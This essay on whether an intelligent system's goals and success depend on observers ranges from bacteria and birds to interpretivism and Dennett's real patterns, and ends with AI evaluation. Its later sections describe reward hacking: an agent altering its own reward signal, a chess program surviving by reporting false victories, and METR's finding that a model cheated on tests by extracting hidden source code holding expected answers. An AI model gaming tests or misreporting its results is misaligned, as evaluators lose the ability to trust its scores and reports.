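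Even with a complete account of the model's workings, researchers could still disagree about what it wants. The model heads for the goal square because its prompt contains that instruction. One researcher may say that the model wants to reach the square, another that it wants to follow the prompt, and a third that only the person who wrote the prompt wants anything. They could change the prompt to test the first two descriptions against each other, but the third researcher might accept every result and still deny that the goal belongs to the model.

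## Can a system set its own goals and judge its own success?

The language model in the maze gets its destination from a prompt. A bacterium swims towards sugar without instructions, and it starves if it doesn't find enough, whether or not anyone is observing it.

Some researchers conclude that a standard of success can come from the system itself. They look for it in what the system needs to survive, in the history that produced it, in its efforts to learn from experience, or in its assessment of its own state. If they are right, an evaluator still has to state a system's goal before testing how well the system reaches it, but doesn't have to create the goal.

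### What a bacterium needs

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) point out that a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature. A bacterium follows them too, but it can fail to find food, and then the chemical reactions that make it up run down. These reactions depend on one another. Some build the membrane, for example, which keeps the ingredients of the others together. This network of reactions continues only under certain conditions, and Barandiaran and colleagues derive the bacterium's norms from them. They say there is something the bacterium ought to do, "not for an external observer but for itself".

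A swimming bacterium registers only whether the sugar concentration around it is rising or falling, and changes the rotation of its flagella, the threads it swims with, accordingly. On average, this takes it to places with more sugar, so its swimming helps maintain the reactions that power the swimming.

A system can have a norm that something else meets for it. A kitten has to stay within a certain temperature range, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the agent. A system can also act without serving its norms. The body of a person with Parkinson's disease produces its own tremors, but they don't serve any of its norms. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore count a system as an agent only if it regulates its own dealings with its surroundings to meet norms of its own. The chess program in the locked office doesn't qualify, because programmers wrote its scoring rule and its circuits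 don't decay when it loses.

Barandiaran and colleagues think that being alive is enough for agency but not necessary, because habits and patterns of brain activity may also maintain themselves. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces this kind of organisation from protocells, simple precursors of living cells, up to human autonomy. An account of agency has to extend beyond survival in some such way, because people pursue many things that don't help them stay alive, and a hunger striker risks death for a goal. But the extension makes it less clear whose norms are at issue. A smoking habit maintains itself, because each cigarette keeps up the craving that leads to the next. Lighting a cigarette then meets a norm of the habit and violates a norm of the body. The habit and the body both maintain themselves, so self-maintenance alone can't determine which norm is the smoker's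 own.

A sceptic such as Searle might also accept that a bacterium will die without sugar but deny that it ought to find any. But the bacterium exists today only because its earlier behaviour kept it alive, which gives survival an advantage over other candidate goals that doesn't depend on anybody's values. An observer could also measure how well the bacterium achieves the goal of going left, but going left doesn't explain why it still exists. Self-maintenance therefore gives a reason to prefer one goal to another, which MacDermott and colleagues' scores for the mouse did not.

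### Scrambling what a system knows

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) turns a similar idea into a measure. In the ordinary technical sense, a system has information about its environment if the states of the two are correlated, so a rock's temperature carries information about the weather. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information as meaningful for a system only if it contributes causally to the system's continued existence. To test this, they imagine scrambling the correlation and checking whether the system lasts as well as before.

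They give three examples:

- Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If someone moved them to random forests, they couldn't find their food, and more of them would die within a year.
- If someone swapped rocks between fields, the rocks would be no more likely to crumble within a year.
- If someone could move hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air, the hurricanes would be in much the same state an hour later.

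Only the birds have information that matters much to them. The value of a system's information is:

value = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

V is the system's viability at the end of a chosen period, roughly the degree to which it still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define V as the negative of the entropy of the system's state, so V is high when the system is almost certain to be in one of a few states. They choose entropy because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. If the atoms are equally likely to be in almost any arrangement, the bacterium is almost certainly dead.

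To apply the test to the bacterium in the sugar gradient, an experimenter would leave its flagella working but make its turns independent of the sugar. The bacterium would wander and be more likely to starve, so the information it senses has positive value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider a mutant that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. The mutant would do better with its information scrambled, so the value is negative, and the mutant is making a mistake in a sense that doesn't depend on an observer.

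They illustrate the measure with a simulated agent in the middle of a row of five places. One of the places, chosen at random, contains food, and the agent knows which. Five equally likely possibilities amount to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits of information. But the agent can eat food in its own place or a neighbouring one without moving, so it makes no difference to the agent which of the three middle places has the food. It only needs to know whether to go left, go right or stay, and the probabilities of these are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6:

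−(0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6) ≈ 1.37 bits

About 60% of the agent's information is therefore meaningful. The remaining 0.95 bits don't matter to the agent, even if an onlooker wants to know exactly where the food is.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist, not the system, supplies the viability function. They reply that the function applies to every physical system, unlike a goal devised for one situation, and that a system can achieve hardly any goal without continuing to exist. They also hope that scientists may one day derive the function from a system's own dynamics. The scientist also chooses the system's boundary, the starting conditions and the period. The period matters because the birds, for example, would hardly be worse off an hour after the move. But the value of their information is still not a matter of opinion. It is relative to a period, much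 as a train's speed is relative to a frame of reference.

Entropy is a more doubtful measure of viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros might lose no viability. A bacterium that froze to death might even gain viability. They could instead use the probability that the bacterium is in one of its viable states, but nobody can list these states. The difficulty suggests that viability isn't simply whatever the scientist decides, because a measure that favours a dead bacterium is wrong.

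Even a perfect measure of this kind would only show what a system's information contributes to its survival. That is not a measure of intelligence, since simple organisms can survive very well with little information. But it could provide the standard of success that definitions like McCarthy's require.

### What a heart is for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan and others look for the standard in a system's past. On their selected-effects account, a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why such things exist now. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and have offspring with hearts, so hearts are for pumping. Searle's imaginary people who value the thumping would prefer noisy hearts, but pumping would still be why anyone has a heart.

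Biologists and philosophers have applied the same idea to information. In a well-known example that Kolchinsky and Wolpert retell, a frog snaps at small black spots because in the past such spots were usually flies, and frogs that ate flies did well. If a frog now snaps at a pellet, it has made a mistake, even if nobody sees it. But flies and small black spots went together in the ponds where frogs evolved, so perhaps nothing in that history determines whether the snap is for catching flies, food or small black things. The same problem arose for the mouse that might have been after cheese or anything yellow.

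Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject the historical approach for their own purposes because it depends on the past and covers only systems that have undergone natural selection. If a laboratory assembled a bacterium identical, atom for atom, to one with billions of years of ancestors, both would swim up a sugar gradient and starve without sugar. On the selected-effects account, only the one with ancestors would swim *for* food. If intelligence is success at a system's own goals, the two might differ in intelligence despite having the same composition and behavior.

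History may still help determine what an artificial system is for, because training resembles selection. A network that learns chess plays many games, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make moves that led to a reward more likely. The network has its current weights because earlier versions won games. By this reasoning, its purpose is to win at chess, even if nobody observes it or an observer mistakes it for a random number generator.

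People chose the reward, but that choice is part of the system's history, like a designer's past labelling of voltages as 0 and 1 in Preston's account of computing. Shepherds likewise chose which dogs to breed, and today's sheepdogs exist because their ancestors were good at herding, regardless of who is looking at them now. A trained network's goal would then also be independent of present observers, but it would not pass Searle's stricter test, which requires the goal to exist even in a world that never had any people.

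Training also differs from natural selection in that it often adjusts a single network repeatedly, and the network has no offspring. Natural selection works through many individuals, some of which leave more offspring than others. An account that requires reproduction will therefore exclude such a network, but one that requires only that past success explain present structure will include it.

If training does give a network a goal, it may not be the goal its makers intended. On the selected-effects account, a model's purpose is whatever explains its present weights. If picking up useless keys helps explain the weights of the language model in the mazes, then picking up keys is part of its purpose, even if its makers intended otherwise and call the habit a fault.

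### Trying to adapt

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He looks at what a system does with its own experience, not at its ancestors or survival. "Insufficient" means that the system has limited speed and memory, must work in real time, and must accept tasks and information that nobody prepared it for.

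For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an instinct or a conventional computer program, however well it works. He says adaptation means "the attempt, not the consequence". If a mouse finds cheese on the left ten days in a row and goes left on the eleventh, it has adapted even if someone has moved the cheese, because Wang judges a change in behaviour by the system's past experience and not by what happens next.

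Legg and Hutter would also defend the mouse, as they defend the player who says "yes" and gets shot. But Wang doesn't need their vast range of environments, or the reference machine that weights them, because he compares the system's behaviour only with its actual experience. He also objects that their definition ignores limits on computing power. People don't usually consider it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best.

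This definition puts much of the standard inside the system, but not all of it. Experience rarely determines which change is right. The mouse's experience, for example, fitted both a rule about Mondays and a rule about smells, so a judge needs some principle for preferring one to the other. Wang uses a logic that he designed for a reasoning program called NARS, but that logic does not come from the mouse's experience. NARS also takes tasks from its users as well as generating its own, so it can adapt by its own standards to a goal that somebody else has set.

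*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks could play a "slightly larger role". This would fit better with how people speak of intelligence in animals and human experts, and with research on deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from rewards. The suggestion is somewhat persuasive, because we would hardly call someone an expert if they responded to every failure with a reasonable change of approach but never got any better.

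Wang could partly accept this. He says intelligence helps only in a world that changes but is fairly stable, and in such a world a system that learns well from experience will usually succeed. Success is then good evidence of intelligence, as a quick find was for the viewers of the mouse films. The two positions differ on a system that learns well but has bad luck. Its bad luck makes it less intelligent if success is part of intelligence, but only makes it look less intelligent to a judge if success is just evidence. Giving success a larger role also brings back the question of who chooses the tasks.

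### Who benefits from dry laundry?

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, treats a system's assessment of its own state as part of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions, and calls the second ability gainability. In one of his examples, two people predict a good olive harvest equally well. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves the olive presses and makes a fortune by renting them out. The second person has greater gainability.

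Gainability has two parts. A system must be able to think of actions open to it and to judge how good its present state is. Chen includes self-assessment because he thinks bacteria, viruses and plants would otherwise count as intelligent. Since the system judges what counts as a benefit, that benefit need not be its own survival. A parent who works hard for the family can be acting intelligently even if the parent ends up worse off.

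The line is hard to draw where Chen wants it. He illustrates self-assessment with chess programs, which give every position a number. A bacterium detects whether the sugar is increasing and swims accordingly, which looks like a very simple assessment of its situation. If the chess program's number counts as self-assessment, he needs a reason why the bacterium's response doesn't. He also says current AI agents lack gainability, so he must require more than a number. He connects gainability with a minimal sense of self but gives no test for one.

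Chen accepts that judgments of benefit vary with the observer. When an animal licks its wound, an observer who believes licking helps wounds heal will call the behaviour intelligent, and one who believes it causes infection won't. Chen thinks this variation is harmless because the ordinary idea of intelligence already includes subjective elements. For example, searching the internet is intelligent if you believe it contains the information you need.

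But the belief that matters in the internet example is the searcher's, while in the wound example it is that of the onlookers, who disagree about medicine. A vet could determine whether licking helps that wound without asking anyone's opinion of the animal. The example therefore shows that observers can be mistaken about benefit, but it doesn't show that benefit depends on them.

Chen's proposed test still depends on an external observer. He imagines a laundry robot in a simulated world, where testers ask it when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in. They measure its gainability by how wet the clothes are at the end. But dry clothes benefit the people who wear them, and the test doesn't show that the robot values them. The robot could get full marks even if it were useless at judging its own state.

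### Marking one's own work

If the testers instead let the robot decide what counts as success, and it found drying clothes difficult, it could decide that damp clothes are good enough or that drying them was never its goal. A student who sets and marks their own exam can always pass, so the mark doesn't show what they know. AI developers face this problem in practice when they have a model rate its own work.

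In section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who keeps a diary of a private sensation and writes "S" whenever it occurs. The diarist can't check whether today's sensation is the same as last week's, except by whether it seems the same. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right," Wittgenstein writes, and he concludes that we can't talk about "right" here at all. He is discussing the meaning of a word in a private language, but his point also applies to goals. If a system has succeeded whenever it judges that it has, it can never fail, so calling it successful gives us no information about it.

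Suppose an artificial agent learns from a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing its task. If it finds out how to change that number, it can stop doing the task and give itself the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter kept the reward out of the agent's control for this reason. One observer may say that the agent has failed at its task, while another says that it has succeeded perfectly at its real goal, a high number. If the agent's own assessment is the final authority, the second observer is always right.

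### What hunger can check

Defenders of self-given standards can reply that setting a standard is different from deciding whether one has met it. A bacterium's norms may come from its own organisation, but the bacterium doesn't control whether there is sugar in front of it. If its sensors wrongly register rising sugar levels, it will starve. Similarly, a mouse that predicts cheese behind the yellow door may find an empty room. The mouse can check its prediction against the room, whereas Wittgenstein's diarist had only an impression to go by.

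This reply counters the idea that self-given standards are always empty. A system can starve or find a room empty without an observer. But failed predictions are a weaker check than they seem, because a system can avoid them by predicting very little, such as by staying in a dark room and always predicting darkness. The dark room is still a bad choice for a mouse because there is no food in it, so the prediction check has to be combined with something the system can lose. Chen requires benefit as well as prediction for a related reason, since a weather forecasting system predicts well but few people call it intelligent.

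An organism can't avoid death by judging itself successful, but survival is a crude test of how well it acts. A mouse usually survives missing one piece of cheese, and a mouse that acts sensibly can still be killed by a cat. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reduce the effect of luck by considering a distribution of cases instead of one animal's fate. Even so, survival is weak evidence of success at goals that don't affect it, such as playing chess well.

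Most artificial systems have even less to lose. If someone scrambled the chess program's information about the board, it would play terribly, but the program would remain intact. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test, that information therefore has no meaning for the program, just as information about the field has none for a rock.

Over five years the result might be different, because the owner may delete a program that plays badly and keep one that plays well. The position on the board would then matter to the program's survival. The owner would be part of the program's environment, as a cat is part of a mouse's, and the program's dependence on the owner would be a fact about the program. But the owner's standard would determine whether it survived. If the owner couldn't tell good chess from bad, a program that played badly but reported brilliant victories might last longest.

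A robot that has to find its own charger comes closer to the bacterium. If it misjudges the way, its battery runs down, and nobody has to point out the mistake. But a robot with a flat battery keeps its structure and works again as soon as someone charges it, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. If viability means low entropy, the robot has lost very little of it. An engineer can define viability as staying charged instead, but then the engineer has set the standard. A machine that also had to repair and replace its own parts would leave the engineer much less to decide.

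## Who judges the observer, and can there be intelligence that nobody sees?

According to the claim about constitution, a robot isn't intelligent apart from observers, even if it can repair itself and starve because of its own mistakes. This claim faces two objections. The first is that the observer presumably has to be intelligent too, and so needs another observer. The second is that animals were solving problems long before anybody was there to judge them.

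Philosophers have discussed both objections mostly as they apply to beliefs and desires. Byrne (1998), in *Interpretivism*, examines the view that people always believe and desire exactly what an ideal interpreter would judge that they do, and that we can know this by reflection alone. He finds the view in Dennett and in Donald Davidson, who wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn". An interpreter needs beliefs to interpret anyone, just as a judge of intelligence presumably needs intelligence.

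### Checking the judge

If a teacher judges that a pupil is intelligent, a sceptical parent may want someone to check the teacher, and then someone to check the checker. This regress has no natural end, but it concerns only what people can know. A cook who checks an oven thermometer against a second thermometer, and the second against a third, must eventually stop without being certain, even though the oven has a temperature all along.

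Byrne describes a stranger regress of this kind. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body without a brain, controlled by a computer on Mars that stores what a typical human would do in any situation. Suppose the body has no thoughts of its own if thinking Martians control it. To judge whether the body thinks, the interpreter must then find out whether the Martians think. But they may be puppets of Venusians, who may be puppets of Plutonians, and so she never reaches a verdict.

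Most people would conclude only that she doesn't know the answer, but this is a serious problem for an interpretivist, who holds that there is no fact if the interpreter can't reach a verdict. Byrne avoids this problem by saying that the puppeteers don't matter. He thinks our considered opinion of the body's mental life should stay the same if someone shrank the computer and put it in the body's head.

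### When each judge waits for another

The regress about existence is harder to escape. It arises from a rule like this:

x is intelligent if and only if some intelligent observer judges x to be intelligent.

Suppose something is intelligent if and only if an intelligent observer judges that it is. If Ann judges that a crow is intelligent, Bob judges that Ann is, and nobody judges Bob, then Bob isn't intelligent. His verdict therefore can't make Ann intelligent, and hers can't make the crow intelligent. The same is true of any chain of judges that ends. If the chain never ends, the rule allows either everyone in it or no one in it to be intelligent, and gives no reason to prefer either answer. So for anyone to be intelligent, someone must be intelligent without depending on another observer's verdict.

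Byrne thinks interpretivists can avoid this problem if they claim less. Their formula mentions belief twice, once for the person being interpreted and once for the interpreter, so he denies that it explains what facts about belief consist in. He takes it to mean only that the facts and the best judgments always match, as two clocks can always agree without either making the other run. But someone who thinks that observers make things intelligent can't accept this solution, because a guaranteed match doesn't show that the judgments make anything intelligent.

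### A crow before there were people

Imagine a crow that lived millions of years before the first humans. It can't reach a grub in a hollow log, so it breaks off a twig, strips the leaves and fishes the grub out. The hole in the next log is deeper, and the crow picks a longer twig.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether those things are pious because the gods love them. We can ask the same about the crow. Would people judge it intelligent because it was intelligent, or was it intelligent because people would judge it to be?

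Crispin Wright and Mark Johnston each developed a modern version of this contrast, which Byrne summarises. Our best opinions about something may match the facts because we are skilful or lucky, or because the concept itself guarantees the match. Johnston calls concepts of the second kind judgment-dependent.

The crow's success seems to favour the first answer. The crow got the grub because it could find a twig that suited the hole, and any judgment people might make millions of years later had no part in that. If intelligence explains the crow's success, that intelligence existed before there were people to judge it.

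A defender can reply that the crow's abilities explained its success, but counted as intelligence only once people existed to classify them that way. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, makes a similar argument about belief. Some philosophers reject interpretivism because they think our ancestors must have had beliefs before they could evolve the ability to interpret one another. Curry answers that these philosophers are unwittingly applying their own idea of belief to the ancestors they imagine. It is just as easy to imagine that the ancestors had only dispositions, and that patterns of these became beliefs when people began to interpret one another.

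Weeds are like this, since dandelions grew and spread before there were gardeners but were not yet weeds. If intelligence is similar, the crow lacked only membership of a category that people later found useful. The defender has then conceded a lot, because the crow could already solve problems, and by McCarthy's definition the computational part of that ability is its intelligence.

### An ideal observer

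Defenders who want the crow to have been intelligent at the time can say it was intelligent because an ideal observer, had she been there, would have judged it so. Nobody has to judge this observer in turn, since she doesn't exist, but we have to describe her without just saying that she recognises intelligence when she sees it.

The observer's presence can also change what she is there to judge. A crow might be so shy that it uses twigs only when it is alone. Hidden cameras would solve that problem, but Byrne describes harder cases. In one, a creature with very sharp senses believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing it. It would notice an interpreter who arrived, however discreetly, and would lose that belief. Another creature gives off rays that confuse any interpreter nearby. Its own beliefs produce the rays, so she can't find out what it believes by imagining it without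 the rays.

Wright's work suggests an amendment, which is to claim only that *if* an interpreter were present, the creature would believe whatever she judged it to believe. This deals with the creature that notices observers, but not with the confusing rays. It also doesn't cover creatures that nobody is interpreting, such as the prehistoric crow.

Even a complete view of a creature's behaviour may not reveal everything it believes or understands. Byrne imagines someone who glimpses a rabbit while walking through a forest, shows no sign of having seen it, and soon forgets it. The walker briefly believed there was a rabbit ahead, and would have told a rabbit hunter who came along just then. No hunter came, so an interpreter who knows only what the walker did will miss the belief. Similarly, a crow may see how to reach a grub, leave it because it isn't hungry, and die that night without ever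 having shown that it knew how.

The obvious remedy is to tell the interpreter what the creature would have done in every other situation. But then she no longer resembles anyone who interprets people in real life, and Byrne says that any argument for interpretivism that starts from what ordinary interpreters can do will fail. The remedy has a further problem when applied to intelligence. If a complete list of what the crow would do settles whether it is intelligent, the observer who reads the list isn't needed to settle it.

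Byrne also considers the more modest view that the interpreter may overlook beliefs but is never wrong when she ascribes one. This fails too, because someone who says there is a cup on the table and reaches for it may be hiding a suspicion that it is an illusion. To rule that out, the interpreter would again have to know what the person would do in other circumstances.

A last, weaker version has the ideal observer judge only whether a thing can think at all, which Byrne links to the Turing test. He grants that this version may have no convincing counterexamples, but suspects it appeals to people only because other humans seem so obviously to think. It also gives only a sufficient condition for thinking, so it allows for a thinker that an ideal observer would fail to recognise.

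### A scorekeeper that understands nothing

If the judge doesn't have to be intelligent, the regress stops at the first step. The chess program's own routine detects checkmate without understanding chess, and a referee program can check which of Frosini's virtual robots is still alive.

But we can easily do without a judge of this kind. Byrne imagines a theory, which he calls implausible, that believing that snow is white is the same as being disposed to produce the words "snow is white". Its supporters could add an interpreter who looks for that disposition and announces the belief, but the theory would work the same without her. Similarly, if a scorekeeper calls a crow intelligent when it reaches nine grubs out of ten, whether the crow reaches that many doesn't depend on the scorekeeper.

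A defender may say that nine out of ten matters only because somebody chose that rule, which makes that person the observer. If the observer has to be intelligent, the regress starts again.

### Observers who judge one another

People constantly interpret each other rather than forming a single line of judges, and Davidson thought this mutual interpretation was necessary for thought. He asked what makes a child's word "table" refer to tables. The child's response has many causes, some in the room and some on the surface of the child's body. An adult who responds to both the table and the child picks out the cause they share. Without a second creature, Davidson wrote, "there can be no answer" to the question of what the first is responding to.

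Byrne finds this extraordinary. It seems to follow that if no one ever overhears him saying "chair", there is no answer to what he means by it. Davidson can't reply that a listener would have understood Byrne, because that would remove the need for an actual second creature. There would also be no answer to whether a solitary crow was responding to the grub.

A circle of observers also fails to establish that any intelligence exists. If Ann and Bob judge only each other, the rule again allows both of them to be intelligent or neither. The circle differs from money, which exists even though it depends on mutual acceptance, because people don't have to be money to accept it, whereas this rule requires them to be intelligent already before their judgments count.

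In *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, Slors (2015) finds a related circle in Dennett's account. Dennett holds that people can discern beliefs only by adopting the intentional stance, so he can't simply explain adopting the stance as treating a thing as having beliefs.

Slors avoids the circle with an idea from Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne. Natural selection gave frogs a basic directedness towards flies, and they have it whether or not anyone ascribes it to them. Our ancestors started with directedness of this kind. They trained one another to respond to tools, words and rules, and eventually learned to describe each other as having beliefs and desires. On this account, taking the intentional stance is a human social practice that can be explained by describing what people do. But the practice grows out of something that needs no observer, which is a problem for the view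 that observers come first. The crow with its twig would have had at least this basic directedness, even with nobody watching.

### A human standard for every creature

A defender can instead use actual human responses as the standard and apply it to every case. Byrne shows how this works for moral goodness. Suppose a thing is good if an impartial person would judge it good, where "person" means human beings as they actually are. Then moral facts would have been the same even if people's moral judgments had been different. By a similar rule, the crow was intelligent long before there were people, and would have been intelligent even if people had never evolved.

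The regress also stops if people set the standard just by responding as they do, without first having to qualify as intelligent. But observers would then have a very small role, because their responses would only settle which property people call "intelligent", as they perhaps do with "red". The crow had that property regardless of how anyone responded.

The standard may also be too human. Byrne notes that if an ideal interpreter must be an idealised human, there could be no believers whose language humans could not interpret. By the same standard, a creature that solved its problems in ways too strange for any human to recognise would not count as intelligent. It seems more natural to say that the creature would be intelligent and we would fail to notice.

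### Patterns that nobody has noticed

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) supports his middle position on belief with an account of what makes a pattern real. His first example is six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, forming five black bars, and added random errors, few in some pictures and many in others.

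One can describe any such picture by listing its 900 dots, which takes 900 bits. If there is a pattern, one can instead state the rule for the bars and then identify the dots that break it. When a proportion p of the dots are wrong, the most efficient code for the errors needs on average about:

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits

| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits needed for the errors |
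|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

If the rule takes another 50 bits, the description of a picture with a quarter of its dots wrong is still 120 bits shorter than the full list. When half the dots are wrong, the rule saves no bits. Dennett says a pattern exists if some description is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

This criterion is strict. In any one language there are far too few short descriptions for every picture to have one, so fewer than one in 10³⁰ of the possible pictures have a description that saves more than 100 bits. An observer can't put a pattern into the others by looking at them differently, but can easily miss a pattern that is there. Dennett points out that if someone converted a noisy bar code into a string of letters and digits, most people would take it for random. A creature with other senses might see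 the pattern at once.

Dennett still links patterns to observers, since he thinks a pattern must be recognisable in principle, but no one has to actually recognise it. The prehistoric crow's movements had a pattern if "it fits the twig to the hole" helps describe them more briefly than a list of every movement would. The regress doesn't arise, because one description can be shorter than another without an intelligent judge.

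His second example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours that are on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. A glider, which Frosini also used, is a pattern of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. One can predict its position after 400 steps on a grid of 200 by 200 cells by applying the rule 16 million times, or by calculating that it will move 100 cells along the diagonal if nothing gets in its way.

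A large enough arrangement of gliders and other patterns can work as a computer, so it could play chess against itself, like the program in the locked office. Dennett cites an estimate that one such computer, which could also copy itself, would need about 10¹³ cells. It would fill a screen three kilometres wide and look like a hazy glow to most people. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess could predict what the cells would do next by looking for a good move.

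This example shows a weakness in the criterion. The starting position and Conway's rule already give a short and complete description of everything that will happen on the grid. Thinking about chess mostly saves an observer time, which would matter little to Dennett's super-physicists.

### Two good patterns

Dennett himself raises the main objection to this middle position, which is that two observers may find different patterns that are equally good. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on what comes next in some data. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Jones makes more bets with less effort, and both get rich.

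Jones and Brown then bet on the behaviour of a woman called Ella, each with a different account of what she believes and wants. Davidson compared such rival accounts to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because switching between the two scales never changes what is being said about the weather, whereas Jones and Brown sometimes make opposite bets. Each wins some of these bets, and perhaps neither can learn anything from his losses that would improve his account. In that case, Dennett says, there is no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs, and the choice between them is "up to the observer".

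This concession is limited, because Jones and Brown are choosing between two accounts that work, and their choice couldn't make a bad account work. Dennett remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, only by selling them. Jones and Brown also agree that Ella has beliefs and acts on them. To cast doubt on the crow's intelligence in the same way, someone would need an account that left out intelligence and still predicted equally well which twig the crow would choose at an unfamiliar log.

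A harder question for Dennett is which real patterns count as intelligence, since bar codes and gliders are real patterns but aren't intelligent. In *Street Smarts*, Curry (2021) combines Dennett's patterns with a role for the observer. On Curry's view, a person's ability to solve problems is a real pattern whether or not anyone interprets it, but it counts as intelligence only relative to somebody's model of an intelligent person. Being intelligent then means being better than others at solving the intellectual problems that an interpreter thinks are worth solving.

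Curry's evidence includes a study by Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko in Usenge, Kenya, where more than 95% of children have parasitic illnesses. The children treat themselves and others with herbal medicines. Those who knew more about these remedies tended to do worse on a test of vocabulary in English, the language of their schools. Many local families put little value on Western schooling. Curry imagines a girl in Usenge whose uncle considers her intelligent, while a teacher from California does not. Curry thinks both are right, because it is a fact that she is intelligent by the uncle's model and unintelligent by the teacher's.

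But the uncle and the teacher may agree about everything the girl can do. She can choose the right plant for a fever and can't define many English words, and neither fact depends on a model. The uncle and the teacher differ over which problems matter, so Curry's account supports the claim about standards more than the claim about constitution. The crow's skill with twigs didn't depend on anyone's model either. An uncle who values practical skill and a teacher who values vocabulary would agree that the crow could get the grub, but they might disagree about whether that was enough to make it intelligent.

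## What follows for judging artificial systems?

The uncle and the teacher in Usenge can at least agree about what the girl can do. People who test AI systems often seem to disagree even about what a system can do. They may score the same runs by different rules, put different software around the same model, or rely on a check that turns out to be faulty.

### One model, three scores

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures how long a task an AI model can handle and calls the result the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this isn't how long the model can keep running. It is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gives the model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

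P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2. If β is 1, the model completes a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends on what METR does with such runs:

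| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the runs) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its suite has too few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more. If METR discards the runs with cheating, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

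The choice of rule depends on what someone wants to know. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a long programming job as instructed should count cheating as failure. Someone who worries about what a model could do by any means might count it as success, because finding a hidden answer takes skill, though not the skill that METR designed the task to test. Discarding the runs may overstate the model's ability if it cheats mostly on tasks that it can't solve honestly.

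None of the rules changes what the model did in a run, and METR could also be wrong about what it did. If METR misses the cheating, it records an honest success. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks, but it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

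### What counts as GPT-6 Astra?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games from ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of general problem-solving. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness in September 2026 and 99.9% with another.

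With the standard harness, the model selects what to write down and carries only those notes through the game. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
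|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning effort setting makes a big difference with the standard harness but hardly any with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

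The model is the same in every row, but the system being tested varies. Imagine a chess player who forgets everything after each move except what she has written on a card. On some days she can also remember her reasoning, and she plays much better. Her friends might disagree about which games show how good she is. ARC Prize sees a use for both harnesses. The standard one makes comparisons fair by giving every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it.

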